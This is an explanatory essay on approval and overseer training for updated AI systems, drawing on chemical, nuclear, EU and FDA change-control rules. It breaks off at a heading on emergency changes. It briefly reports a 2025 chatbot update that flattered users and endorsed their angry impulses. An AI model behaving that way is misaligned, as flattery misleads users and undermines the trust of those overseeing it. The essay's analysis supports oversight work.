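# Change control for deployed AI systems: when an updated system may run, and whether its overseers must be told and trained first

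## What a change gate does and whom it protects

Organisations usually modify their systems after putting them into service. Engineers reroute pipes in a chemical plant, airlines load new software into their aircraft, and AI developers replace their models with newer versions, sometimes several times a year. A change gate is a decision that the modified system must pass before it runs in service. Someone with the authority to refuse reviews the changes and the test results, and in some industries also checks whether the operators have learned to handle the modified system. Chemical companies call the procedure around this decision management of change, and software companies call it a launch review.

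The gate protects the people a failure would hurt, such as site workers, passengers or patients. It also protects the overseers, whose job is to watch the system, override it or stop it. An overseer who learned how the system behaved before a change may misjudge it afterwards, and the passengers and patients depend on that judgement.

### Why people modify working systems, and what goes wrong

Much of the pressure to modify a system is commercial. Kletz (1976), in *Must Plant Modifications Lead to Accidents?*, a safety newsletter for a division of the British firm Imperial Chemical Industries, observed that many modifications raise output or efficiency, or meet demand for a purer product, and that a company unwilling to make any could not survive a changing market. AI systems also need updating because, as Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity*, a deployed model loses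 accuracy as the world drifts away from its training data. Freezing the model is therefore not a safe alternative to updating it.

A modification is a hazard because it can undo something that the original designers got right for a reason nobody remembers. At one plant in Kletz's collection, the pipe that supplied the breathing masks branched off the top of the compressed-air main, and it gave no trouble for thirty years. Then a crew renewed the main and put the branch at the bottom, where water collects, and a man wearing a mask inside a vessel got a faceful of water. He signalled to a colleague and came out unharmed. In a worse case, somebody had blanked off a storage tank's six-inch vent and left a three-inch opening as the vent instead. The smaller vent choked, operators blew air at 75 pounds per square inch into a tank built for 5, and the end blew off and killed two men. That modification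 had cost so little that it needed only a maintenance permit, and ICI never found out who had made it or when.

The best-known case is the explosion at the Nypro chemical works in Flixborough, England. In March 1974 the factory fitted a temporary bypass pipe. Two months later the pipe failed and about 50 tons of hot cyclohexane escaped. The vapour cloud exploded, killing 28 people. The men who built the pipe lacked the specialist knowledge needed for such pipework and, as Kletz put it, "did not know what they did not know". IChemE (2024), the professional body for chemical engineers, quotes the official inquiry's finding that there was "no overall control or planning of the design, construction, testing or fitting".

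These accidents were hand-picked, so they don't show how many modifications went well. For software, Google's *Introduction* to its handbook on running large services puts the share of outages that result from changes to a live system at roughly 70%. Google gives no method for this figure, and it doesn't measure the risk of any one change. Still, it fits what the plant engineers found, as does a warning in HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures*, guidance from the British safety regulator. It warns that a change may affect parts of a plant far from where it was made, so someone who inspects only the new pipe will miss those effects.

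### The usual sequence of a change

Guidance for chemical plants and AI developers' published accounts describe a broadly similar order of steps, starting with a written proposal, though few organisations follow every step. The typical form in *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, has room for the change's purpose, technical basis, safety implications, required training and, if it is temporary, duration. Kletz wanted three questions answered before anyone filled in the form: whether the modification was necessary, whether it was worth the cost, and what else the plant could do instead. The proposal is meant to catch unnecessary changes, and ICI found that the procedure led to fewer modifications as well as better ones.

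The next step is to sort changes by importance, which should catch large changes that look small and save reviewers' time for them. For a minor, well-understood change, OSHA considers a checklist and review by one authorised person sufficient, provided the people affected are told. A complex change may need a full hazard study and signatures from operations, maintenance and safety.

Reviewers then look for side effects. On Kletz's form, the assessors first underlined every factor that the proposal altered, from temperature to means of escape, and then answered eighteen questions. He thought that if the form had only the questions, people would end up ticking boxes without thinking. He also wanted two or three people to fill it in together, since much of the value lay in their disagreements. Even careful review can still miss problems when it takes changes one at a time. At one plant, the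 start-up team had tried to think through each modification as they made it. A year later, the staff repeated the whole study of the pressure-relief system and found twelve places where its original assumptions no longer held.

Testing is meant to catch problems nobody foresaw. According to IChemE, the Flixborough inquiry recommended that a competent person inspect and test any hazardous pressure system after a significant modification and before its return to use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a candidate version of the model behind ChatGPT. The company runs the candidate through sets of fixed questions and safety evaluations, and has experts talk to it at length. It then tries the candidate on a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old version.

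Approval makes named people responsible for the decision. Kletz's division required written authorisation from a competent manager and a competent engineer for every modification, however cheap. This requirement catches changes that nobody has taken responsibility for, and it forces somebody to weigh conflicting evidence. When OpenAI was deciding whether to launch an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, the measured results looked good, but some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, which turned out to flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. The company later called the launch the wrong decision.

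Briefing and training should catch any mismatch between the changed system and what its overseers expect of it. Under OSHA's guidance, operators learn the altered procedures before the change. Ideally, the people who authorised the work then take a last look before the system restarts because, in Kletz's words, "what does not look right is usually not right".

Monitoring catches problems that every earlier step missed, and rolling back to the previous version limits the damage. OpenAI released its April update over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

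The plant guidance focuses mostly on steps taken before restart, while Google names gradual release, quick detection and safe rollback as its best practices for managing change. I expect much of this difference arises because a chemical plant can't roll back an explosion.

### Effect, notice and training

OpenAI's published list of checks has no step for briefing the people who rely on the model. The company expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. In a case like that, a change can take effect before its overseers hear of it or complete training on it, whereas a plant manager would normally coordinate all three.

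In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The supplier installs a new version at 2 a.m. on Tuesday. It raises fewer false alarms, but it also misses some patients the old version would have flagged. The night nurse sees no warnings and assumes that no patient is developing sepsis. The hospital's AI supervisor does not open the supplier's email about the update until Thursday, and the nurses are not trained on the new version until the following Monday.

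Notice lag is the time between a change taking effect and the overseers being told of it. The lag is 55 hours for the supervisor and lasts until Monday for the nurses, unless the supervisor passes the message on, so one change can have a different notice lag for each group of overseers. If the email had arrived the week before, there would have been no lag. The three events can also happen in other orders. The nurses might take a course on the new version in March, see the supplier postpone it, and then get it one night in May without being told.

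Telling people about a change does not train them to work with it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule for chemical plants, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, requires that affected workers be both "informed of, and trained in, the change" before start-up. An email can tell a nurse that the alarm threshold has moved, but she needs practice to learn what the absence of an alarm now means. Until then, as Ferrario and Hatherley describe it, her expectations are still based on the earlier version, and she may be unable to explain why the same patient data now produce a different result. They call this condition update opacity.

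A developer can't give notice of a change it doesn't know about. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a March 26 edit to the company's programming assistant, Claude Code. The edit was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning at every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10 and published its explanation on April 23, four weeks after the fault began. Prompt notice also doesn't ensure that a change is a good one. When Anthropic lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort on March 4, it explained why in a message in the product, but users complained and the company reversed the decision on April 7.

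### Three kinds of overseer

Operators are the people at the controls, such as a nurse on a ward, a pilot, or a technician in a plant's control room. They see one case at a time and may have only seconds to act. They can reject a single output or switch to manual operation, but they rarely have time to study what changed. Ferrario and Hatherley note that a clinician may have every right to read the update documents but no realistic chance of doing so during acute care.

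Customers that use an AI system may also assign staff to supervise it, like the hospital's AI supervisor. These people can spot a pattern across hundreds of cases and suspend the system's use. Hosted models are harder for them to supervise, because the provider runs the model on its own computers and controls when it changes. In the Australian government's standard for its own agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35* lists notifying stakeholders and updating training among the steps of a new deployment. It also tells agencies to understand automatic model updates, including any option to disable them.

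The developer's own safety and monitoring teams are closest to the change. They can see problems across many customers and restore the old version for everyone. They also oversee models that the company uses internally, where there may be no customer to complain. In the hospital's case, these teams have to tell the supervisor about an update, and the supervisor has to tell the nurse. Any delay in either step adds to the nurse's notice lag.

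### The parts of an AI system that can change

The answer a user receives from an AI system depends on several parts, and a developer can change each of them separately. One part is the model weights, the numbers set by training that turn an input into an output. New training changes the weights, and the results are hard to predict from what went into it. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model flatter users.

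The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's request. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between uses of a tool and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

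Routing decides which server or model handles a request. On August 5, 2025, a routing fault sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a different purpose, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On August 29, a change in how the company spread traffic between servers made the fault more common. At the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, InfoQ (2025) reported.

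Safety filters are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. They can also determine which model answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a filter on the Fable 5 model detects a restricted biology task, a different model, Opus 5, takes over the request. A developer that makes such a filter stricter therefore changes which model some users are talking to, without changing either model. The filters on Opus 5 also read material from connected tools, such as web search results or a company's files, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns that material the user never typed can trigger a switch. Connecting a new document store could therefore change which model answers.

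The last item is the serving software, which runs the model on its hardware. In March 2026, a fault in the code that managed conversation history made the programming assistant forgetful, though its weights had not changed. Among the 2025 incidents, InfoQ also lists a misconfigured server that corrupted output and a fault in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code for the chips.

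Small edits to these parts can have wide effects because so many requests pass through the same few components. A sentence added to a system prompt, for example, alters every conversation that uses the prompt. It may also interact with other recent edits, as Anthropic believes its length limit did.

A plant crew usually has to stop the process before replacing a pipe, so somebody must decide whether to restart it. A hosted model may be updated without a stop, since the old version can answer one request and the new version the next. Who decides that a changed system may run, and do its overseers have to finish their training first? How would requirements for approval and training apply when a change reaches 1% of users on Monday and the rest by Friday, or when the developer changes something every day?

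## Deciding which changes need approval

Organisations sort changes into those that need a reviewer's approval and those that can go ahead on the judgement of the people making them, because reviewing every change would take too much time. A large chemical plant, for example, replaces worn parts all the time, and its engineers would have little time for other work if every new gasket needed a hazard study. Wrongly exempting a change from review is hard to recover from, since the change usually also skips the tests and signatures that come with review.

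Regulators' rules for deciding which changes need approval compare a change with different baselines. The rules for American chemical plants use the part's design specification, and those for American nuclear plants use an analysis of possible accidents. The EU's AI Act uses what the maker planned and documented before sale. The rules for medical devices in the United States can use a plan that the regulator approved in advance.

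### Replacement in kind

OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the standard for American sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. The only exemption is a replacement in kind, which the standard defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Every other change must go through the plant's procedure, from the written proposal to training before restart.

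To apply the exemption, an engineer checks the new part against the specification for the old one. If a pump seal wears out and the plant buys a replacement from a different manufacturer, the crew can fit it without a review as long as its material, dimensions and pressure rating all meet the specification. The three-inch tank vent in Kletz's collection, which somebody left in place of a six-inch one, would have failed this check however little the alteration cost, because a vent's size is part of its design.

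This rule needs no estimate of risk, so two engineers with the same specification should reach the same answer. But the specification has to contain everything that matters. When the crew in Kletz's other case renewed the compressed-air main, they moved the branch for the breathing masks from the top of the pipe to the bottom. OSHA requires plants to keep piping diagrams, but these are schematics that show which pipes connect and may not show which side of the main a branch leaves from. A crew working from such a diagram could in good faith have called the new main a replacement in kind.

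The exemption for replacements in kind is hard to apply to an AI model, because nobody specifies the right answer to every input before training. An engineer can test a retrained model, but she can't check it against a complete specification as she would a pump seal. The exemption is easier to apply to hardware. A developer could treat a new server as a replacement in kind if it matched the old one in every specified respect, including its settings, since a misconfigured server can corrupt the output of an unchanged model.

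### The eight criteria for nuclear plants

An American nuclear plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and its procedures and analyzes what would happen in a range of accidents. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the plant's operator make some changes without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), depending on how they affect that analysis. The rule's current text is *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

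The engineers begin by deciding whether the proposal counts as a change under the rule. It does if it affects a function the design relies on, the way staff perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. They then check whether it would alter the technical specifications, which are conditions written into the licence. If it would, the plant needs a licence amendment. If it wouldn't, they go through eight criteria, and meeting any one of them means that the NRC must approve the change first:

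1. An accident that the report analyses would become more than minimally more frequent.
2. Equipment important to safety would become more than minimally more likely to malfunction.
3. An accident that the report analyses would have more than minimally worse consequences.
4. A malfunction of equipment important to safety would have more than minimally worse consequences.
5. A type of accident that the report does not cover would become possible.
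6. Equipment important to safety could malfunction with a result that the report does not cover.
7. The plant would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
8. The plant would depart from the methods of calculation behind its design or safety analysis.

The last criterion prevents a plant whose change failed under the old calculation from switching to a more generous one to pass. The plant may still alter part of a method if the results are essentially the same or more cautious, or adopt a different method that the NRC has approved for that use. AI developers face a similar temptation to switch tests when a new version does badly on an established test and well on a new one.

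The rule also covers procedures, including the operator actions and response times assumed in the safety analysis. Suppose the analysis assumes that operators will start a backup pump within 20 minutes of an alarm. The managers want to add a checking step, and in timed drills with the step added, the crews still finish in 12 minutes. If the engineers find that none of the eight criteria applies, the plant can adopt the new procedure without the NRC's approval. If the crews needed 25 minutes, the accident would have longer to develop before the pump started. The consequences would probably be more than minimally worse, and the plant would need approval.

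The NRC added the word "minimal" to the criteria to loosen them. Under the older rule, plants needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". The agency's staff proposed dropping that term and allowing changes without approval if they increased risk only minimally (NRC, 1999). The rule gives no figure for a minimal increase.

### Changes planned in advance

A maker who expects to keep updating a product can describe the updates before selling it, and a regulator can then treat them as covered by its initial assessment. Both the EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use this approach.

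The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose could put people's safety or rights at risk. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to systems that keep learning after sale if the provider determined those changes in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

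Suppose a program ranks job applicants and keeps learning from recruiters' decisions. If its documentation describes monthly retraining within stated limits on accuracy and bias, a retraining that stays within those limits needs no new assessment. If the supplier starts selling the program for choosing which employees to dismiss, its intended purpose has changed, so it needs a new assessment.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

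Ferrario and Hatherley consider this sorting too coarse for the people who use the systems. A provider can retrain or recalibrate a model, or redesign its interface, without triggering a new assessment, even though the change may alter how much users should rely on the output. The ranking program might become more accurate overall but less accurate for applicants returning from a career break. A recruiter who had learned to trust it on those applicants would then be wrong to do so, even if the system still complied with every requirement. The Act has separate duties on human oversight and instructions for use, but the sorting rule would not identify this update as one she needs to know about.

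The FDA's version is the predetermined change control plan. The guidance now in force is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers devices with AI software. The plan has three parts, and a hypothetical program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans shows how they fit together:

- The description of modifications lists what the maker intends to change. Here the maker will retrain the program twice a year on scans from more hospitals.
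- The modification protocol covers how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change. According to the National Law Review, it deals with data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The stroke program's maker might commit to a minimum detection rate on a set of scans kept out of training.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. In Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the law firm explains that the maker has to consider the modifications together as well as one at a time.

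The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to sell the device. After that, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application, but Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that it must follow the plan exactly. For example, the maker can release a retrained stroke program that reaches the detection rate promised in the plan, but can't lower the target to release one that falls short.

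Extending the program from adults to children would also need a new application, since the plan doesn't mention children, and the maker might not have been able to include them anyway. An earlier draft, which the FDA issued in 2024 for all kinds of device, treated new patient populations as unsuitable for such a plan, according to a newsletter by the consultancy The FDA Group. The same draft included plans for communication and user training in the update procedures, so a maker could commit, before writing an update, to telling clinicians about it.

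The advantage of the FDA's method is that the agency and the maker agree on what counts as acceptable before the maker has a finished new version it wants to sell. A nuclear plant's engineers, by contrast, apply the eight criteria when their colleagues are already waiting for the change. But a plan can cover only the updates that the maker foresees, and foreseeing them is easier for a program that reads brain scans than for a chatbot that people use for almost anything.

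### Sorting the updates of general-purpose models

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* summarises an estimate by The Future Society, a policy organisation, of how many updates a sorting rule for general-purpose AI models would catch. The organisation examined the updates in 143 public changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It found that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk and that 4.8% focused on improving safety or security. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

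The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and matched each type with the sources of systemic risk in the AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. They counted new features, greater capabilities and wider deployment among the factors that raise risk. The 61.1% of updates that "could" raise risk therefore belonged to types with a possible route to harm. The researchers did not find that these updates had made anything more dangerous. Their summary doesn't explain how they assigned borderline updates, or whether two people sorting separately would have agreed.

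Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so the researchers may have counted individual updates within the changelogs, but the summary doesn't give that total. Changelogs also contain only what developers chose to announce, so they would omit a silent change to a system prompt or a fault the developer hadn't noticed. The small share of safety updates may partly reflect what companies like to advertise.

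The Future Society proposes sorting updates by type. Those that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would need a comprehensive risk assessment. The proposal's examples are a longer maximum output for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's Le Chat and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. Minor performance improvements and updates to developers' tools could have a simpler check or none, and regulators would encourage safety updates.

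A developer can apply such a rule quickly, before running any tests, but the type of an update is a poor guide to its effect. OpenAI's April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users brought no new platform or headline feature. Somebody sorting by type might have called it a minor improvement, but OpenAI had to withdraw it. Anthropic also had to withdraw an instruction to keep Claude Code's replies short, which had looked even more trivial. Safety updates need care too, because a stricter filter that blocks dangerous biology questions may also block a hospital laboratory's legitimate ones.

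### When the party that wants the change sorts it

Under all of these rules, the party that wants a change is the first to decide whether it needs approval. The chemical company decides whether its new valve is a replacement in kind, and the device maker decides whether an update fits its plan. Regulators leave this decision to the companies because the companies know their own systems best. But the companies also bear the expense and delay of any review, while a wrong exemption may mainly hurt patients or the plant's neighbours.

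Relabelling a change is one way to avoid review. *Resolution Status of NRC Nov. 3 Comments on Draft NEI 96-07*, by Pietrangelo, sets out the NRC's comments on the American nuclear industry's draft guidance for applying 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC objected to letting a plant connect new equipment to a safety bus, which distributes electricity to safety systems, and skip the evaluation by calling the work maintenance. Whatever the work is called, the extra load could leave less power for equipment that has to work in an accident.

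People can also misclassify changes honestly. An engineer who judges that a change can't affect the cooling system relies on the same understanding of the plant that he used to design the change. If that understanding has a gap, he may make a dangerous change and classify it as harmless. OpenAI seems to have made this kind of error when it misjudged its April update.

The nuclear rule has a partial remedy. A plant must keep a written evaluation of why each change it makes without approval didn't need it. At least every 24 months, it must also send the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation. Plants may report sooner, as NRC (2001) notes, but the regulator may still first learn of a change nearly two years after the plant made it, when a bad change may already have done damage. The written record still lets an inspector check the reasoning, and an engineer who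 has to sign an explanation will probably think harder than one who ticks a box marked "minor".

The NRC now proposes to give plants more of this work. Its draft rule of July 2026 would let them use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). It would also let them change some calculation methods without the agency review now required, if they had an acceptable programme for checking the methods and their uncertainties. Numerical estimates might make these decisions more consistent, since the present rule leaves "minimal" to judgement, but the plant would do the calculation, in some cases with a method it had chosen itself.

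Some buyers of AI have no clear rule for deciding which changes need approval. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed two invented projects, one AI and one conventional software, through the US Defense Department's rules for buying software. They found weak or no guidance on what should trigger retraining or how to manage a model whose performance drifts. This leaves program offices to fill the gaps with their own interpretations, which can differ between offices. The exercise covered the planning documents and didn't show how real offices behave.

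Audits could improve how companies sort their own changes without requiring a review of every change. An outside reviewer might draw 20 of a company's exempted changes at random each year and sort them again without seeing the company's answers. If she decided that four of them needed full review, the company would have good reason to doubt its other exemptions. It would also help if the person who classifies a change did not report to the person waiting to release it.

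### Many small changes

Several changes may each need no approval under the sorting rule, even though a single change with their combined effect would. Suppose a regulator approves an AI system that catches 920 of every 1,000 sepsis cases. The supplier must send an update for review if it catches over 10 fewer cases per 1,000 than the version before. To reduce false alarms, the supplier releases a series of updates that each catch eight fewer cases per 1,000. None of them needs review, but after two updates the system catches 16 fewer cases per 1,000 than the version the regulator approved.

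| Version | Cases caught per 1,000 | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 920 | | |
| Update 1 | 912 | 8 fewer | 8 fewer |
| Update 2 | 904 | 8 fewer | 16 fewer |
| Update 3 | 896 | 8 fewer | 24 fewer |
| Update 4 | 888 | 8 fewer | 32 fewer |
| Update 5 | 880 | 8 fewer | 40 fewer |

No update reaches the limit of 10, so none goes to review. Yet the system now misses 120 patients in every 1,000, up from 80. If the supplier had compared each version with the approved one, update 2 would have gone to review. A rule that allows a loss of up to 10 from one version to the next allows a loss of up to 100 after ten updates, while a rule tied to the approved version never allows more than 10 without a review.

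Comparing each new version with the approved one also makes gradual losses easier to detect. If the supplier tested each version on a fresh sample of 1,000 sepsis cases, the number detected would typically vary by about nine through chance alone. A drop of eight from one version to the next would look like noise every time, but a drop of 40 from the approved version would be hard to attribute to chance. The supplier should keep a working copy of the approved version and run it on the same recent cases as the new one, because this year's patients may be harder to diagnose than those in the original test.

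A reviewer with the authority to refuse update 2 may decide that fewer false alarms are worth 16 more missed cases. Version 2 becomes the baseline for measuring later updates only if the reviewer approves it.

Under the nuclear rule, a plant can move the baseline itself. When it evaluates a new change, it must treat the safety analysis report as already including the revisions from its earlier evaluations. Engineers therefore have to account for earlier changes, which should help them notice when two changes interact. But they also measure each minimal increase from a level that earlier minimal increases have raised. If a plant counted a 5% rise in the frequency of an accident as minimal and made ten such changes, the accident would become about 63% more frequent, because the increases compound.

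OSHA requires chemical plants to have a team update the whole hazard analysis at least every five years, so that it reflects the changes that have accumulated. Five years may be a long wait, since the pressure-relief study in Kletz's newsletter was out of date after one year. The AI Act limits drift by exempting only the changes that the provider determined at the original assessment, so the reference point stays the same however many updates follow. The impact assessment in an FDA plan covers the modifications together, so a maker has to consider their combined effect before starting.

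Improvements can accumulate across updates, just as losses can. The Future Society compared updated models with their initial releases and found that accuracy had risen by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning. A developer may have judged a model safe partly because it couldn't do certain dangerous things, and a series of modest improvements can make that judgement out of date even if no single update looks like a new model. An exemption for minor performance improvements would let all of these updates skip approval unless the developer also tracked their combined effect.

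### Light and strict sorting

The first argument for light sorting is workload. Developers in The Future Society's sample averaged about 1.8 changelogs a month each. If 61.1% of those changelogs led to a comprehensive assessment, each developer would face roughly one assessment a month, and more if some changelogs contained several updates that needed separate assessment. If an assessment took six weeks, a developer would have to run two at once to keep up.

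Regulators are short of people too. The NRC has lost staff faster than usual, and the White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". An agency in that position can't review every change as carefully as it should, and reviewers who see too many trivial changes may start to approve serious ones without enough scrutiny.

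Procedure also tends to grow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how the US government took three years to change one number in its air-quality standard for fine particles. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. He nevertheless wants government agencies to follow a formal process when an update to an AI system amounts to changing the rule that the system applies. If a benefits agency's new model refused a group of applicants whom the old one had accepted, for example, the agency would arguably have changed its policy, even if nobody had meant to. An update that only made the model faster wouldn't need the process.

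Delaying a change can be dangerous. If OpenAI had needed outside approval for its stopgap edit in April 2025, users would have kept getting the flattering version until the approval came.

Past accidents support strict sorting. Any rule that exempted inexpensive work from approval would have allowed the tank vent alteration that killed two men. The argument is stronger for AI because the size of an edit is such a poor guide to its effect. A pipefitter can often see that a new bracket won't affect the reactor, while a developer adding a sentence to a system prompt has much less evidence of what it will affect.

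Unlike plant engineers, AI developers can run thousands of test cases on a changed system before anyone relies on it. They could test every change automatically, however small it looks, and call in human reviewers when the system's behaviour differs too much from that of the last version a reviewer approved. This takes much less work than reviewing every change by hand, and nobody has to guess a change's effect from its description. But it works only as well as the tests, and OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its April update, so a developer would still need people to examine a sample of the changes that pass.

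Urgent repairs need separate treatment. The developer could make the repair at once, tell the overseers, and have a reviewer examine it within a few days. The repair would lapse if nobody approved it by then. This deadline would prevent a temporary change from staying in place without review, as the temporary bypass pipe at Flixborough did.

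## Clearing a changed system to restart

A modified system may not be ready to run even after the change is approved. The approval covers a proposal, and the crew may since have installed something slightly different, left the old instructions in the control room or trained only the day shift. Chemical plants therefore make a second check just before restarting the modified equipment. Nuclear plants and airlines also make a check at this point, but they differ in how much the operators must know before the system can run.

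### What American chemical plants must settle

OSHA's process-safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, splits the duties between two paragraphs. Paragraph (l), on management of change, requires the plant to address the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, revisions to operating procedures, the time needed, and who must authorise it before making any change. The plant must also inform and train the people whose work the change affects, including maintenance staff and contractors, before it starts up the process or the affected part of it.

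Paragraph (i) requires a pre-startup safety review. A modified plant needs one only if the modification is significant enough to alter its written safety information. That information includes the safe limits for temperature and pressure, and the design of interlocks, which automatically shut a valve or stop a pump when a reading passes a set point. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the review must confirm that:

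- the equipment matches its design specification;
- procedures for safety, operation, maintenance and emergencies are in place and adequate;
- the change has met the requirements of paragraph (l);
- every employee who operates the process has completed training.

The duty to train covers more changes than the duty to review. If a plant only rearranges the buttons on a control screen, its limits and interlocks stay the same, so the change may not need a review. The plant must still train its operators on the new layout before start-up.

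Both paragraphs are written for a plant that has stopped. If engineers load a new program into a controller while the process is running, they must still address the points in paragraph (l) first, but the training deadline is less clear. An inspector could reasonably treat the moment the new program takes control as the start-up of the affected part. A similar rule for hosted AI models, which also change without stopping, would need to specify when training is due.

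### A new control program for a reactor

Suppose a resin plant buys a new control program for a reactor. The reaction gives off heat, so the plant adds a flammable ingredient gradually. The old program fed it in at a constant rate until the mixture reached 120 °C, then shut the valve. The new one starts slowing the feed at 110 °C and shuts the valve at 125 °C. Under OSHA's guidance, computer program revisions and changes to interlocks are equipment changes, so the plant must use its change procedure. It also needs a pre-startup safety review, because the new program changes the shut-off point, which is part of the plant's written safety information.

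The standard doesn't give job titles for the people who sign. It leaves that to the plant's own procedure, which in this case produces the following list on a Friday afternoon:

| What the signature confirms | Who signs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The plant has settled the reasons for the change, its safety effects and its duration | Process engineer and safety manager | Signed |
| The controller runs the approved version and shuts the valve at 125 °C | Controls engineer | Signed |
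| The written procedures describe the new program | Operations supervisor | Signed |
| Maintenance staff and contractors whose work is affected have trained | Maintenance supervisor | Signed |
| All 16 operators have trained | Training coordinator | Unsigned: 14 have trained |
| The reactor may restart | Plant manager | Waiting |

Two operators are on leave and have not been trained, which blocks the restart. The manager might take them off the reactor's rota until they have trained, and argue that they are not currently involved in operating it. That seems a fair reading of the standard, as long as neither of them covers a shift before then.

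An operator who came in untrained might see the feed slow at 112 °C. Under the old program, that would have suggested a sticking valve or a blocked pipe. She might switch to manual control and open the valve further, adding fuel when the new program had slowed the feed to prevent overheating.

Training records under the standard must include how the plant verified that each employee understood the material, so an attendance sheet would not be enough to show that she had trained. OSHA's guidance adds that operating instructions need to describe the software's logic, which may not otherwise be apparent to an operator. It also recommends practice on a simulated control panel. The resin plant could also run the new program with water in the reactor, because the review does not have to be complete until hazardous chemicals go in. The operators would learn on the real equipment while the engineers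 tested the valve.

The review checks the equipment against the specification, so it can miss an error in the specification itself. If 125 °C is too hot for this mixture, the controls engineer can still truthfully sign that the valve shuts at 125 °C. The process engineer and the safety manager would have to catch the mistake earlier, when they examine the change's effects.

### Testing and training at nuclear plants

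The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide to plant modifications describes much more testing than OSHA's two paragraphs do. Most of the guide is recommendations, but it also repeats requirements from the agency's other safety standards, which countries use as a reference for their own regulations.

Engineers should plan the tests and set the pass marks while designing the modification, much as a device maker does in a predetermined change control plan. The plant shouldn't rely solely on the supplier's tests, because the supplier may never have tried the complete system in its real setting. On-site tests should cover the whole system as well as the part that changed, and confirm that the modification hasn't disrupted anything connected to it.

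The plant should take extra care with safety software, testing it thoroughly before connecting it and then, if possible, running it alongside the working plant without letting it control anything. The engineers at the resin plant could have run the new program this way for a month to see how often it would have slowed the feed. When a nuclear plant has duplicate safety systems, the IAEA recommends modifying one and collecting results before changing the others, if practicable. The plant's safety committee then reviews a report of the tests, and plant management decides whether normal operation can begin.

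The guide lists operator training alongside the tests and document updates that a modification needs before it goes into operation. The training should cover accidents as well as normal operation, and the plant should give people time to get used to the changes. OSHA explicitly requires training to be completed before start-up. The guide's wording is looser, but the intended order is the same.

Periodic training can't replace training on a change before restart. Under 10 CFR 55.59, licensed operators of American reactors take part in a requalification programme that runs for up to 24 months at a time and covers changes to the plant's design and procedures. If a plant relied on this programme alone, its operators could run modified equipment for months before being trained on it. The gap could be even longer at chemical plants that relied on OSHA's refresher training, which is required at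 least every three years.

Nuclear crews practise on simulators, so the plant has to modify those too. If it updates the simulator late, the crew trains for the old version of the plant, and if it does so months early, the crew practises the new responses while still working with the old equipment. The best time to train is probably shortly before the restart, but that is when a delayed project has the least time to spare.

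### Temporary and emergency changes

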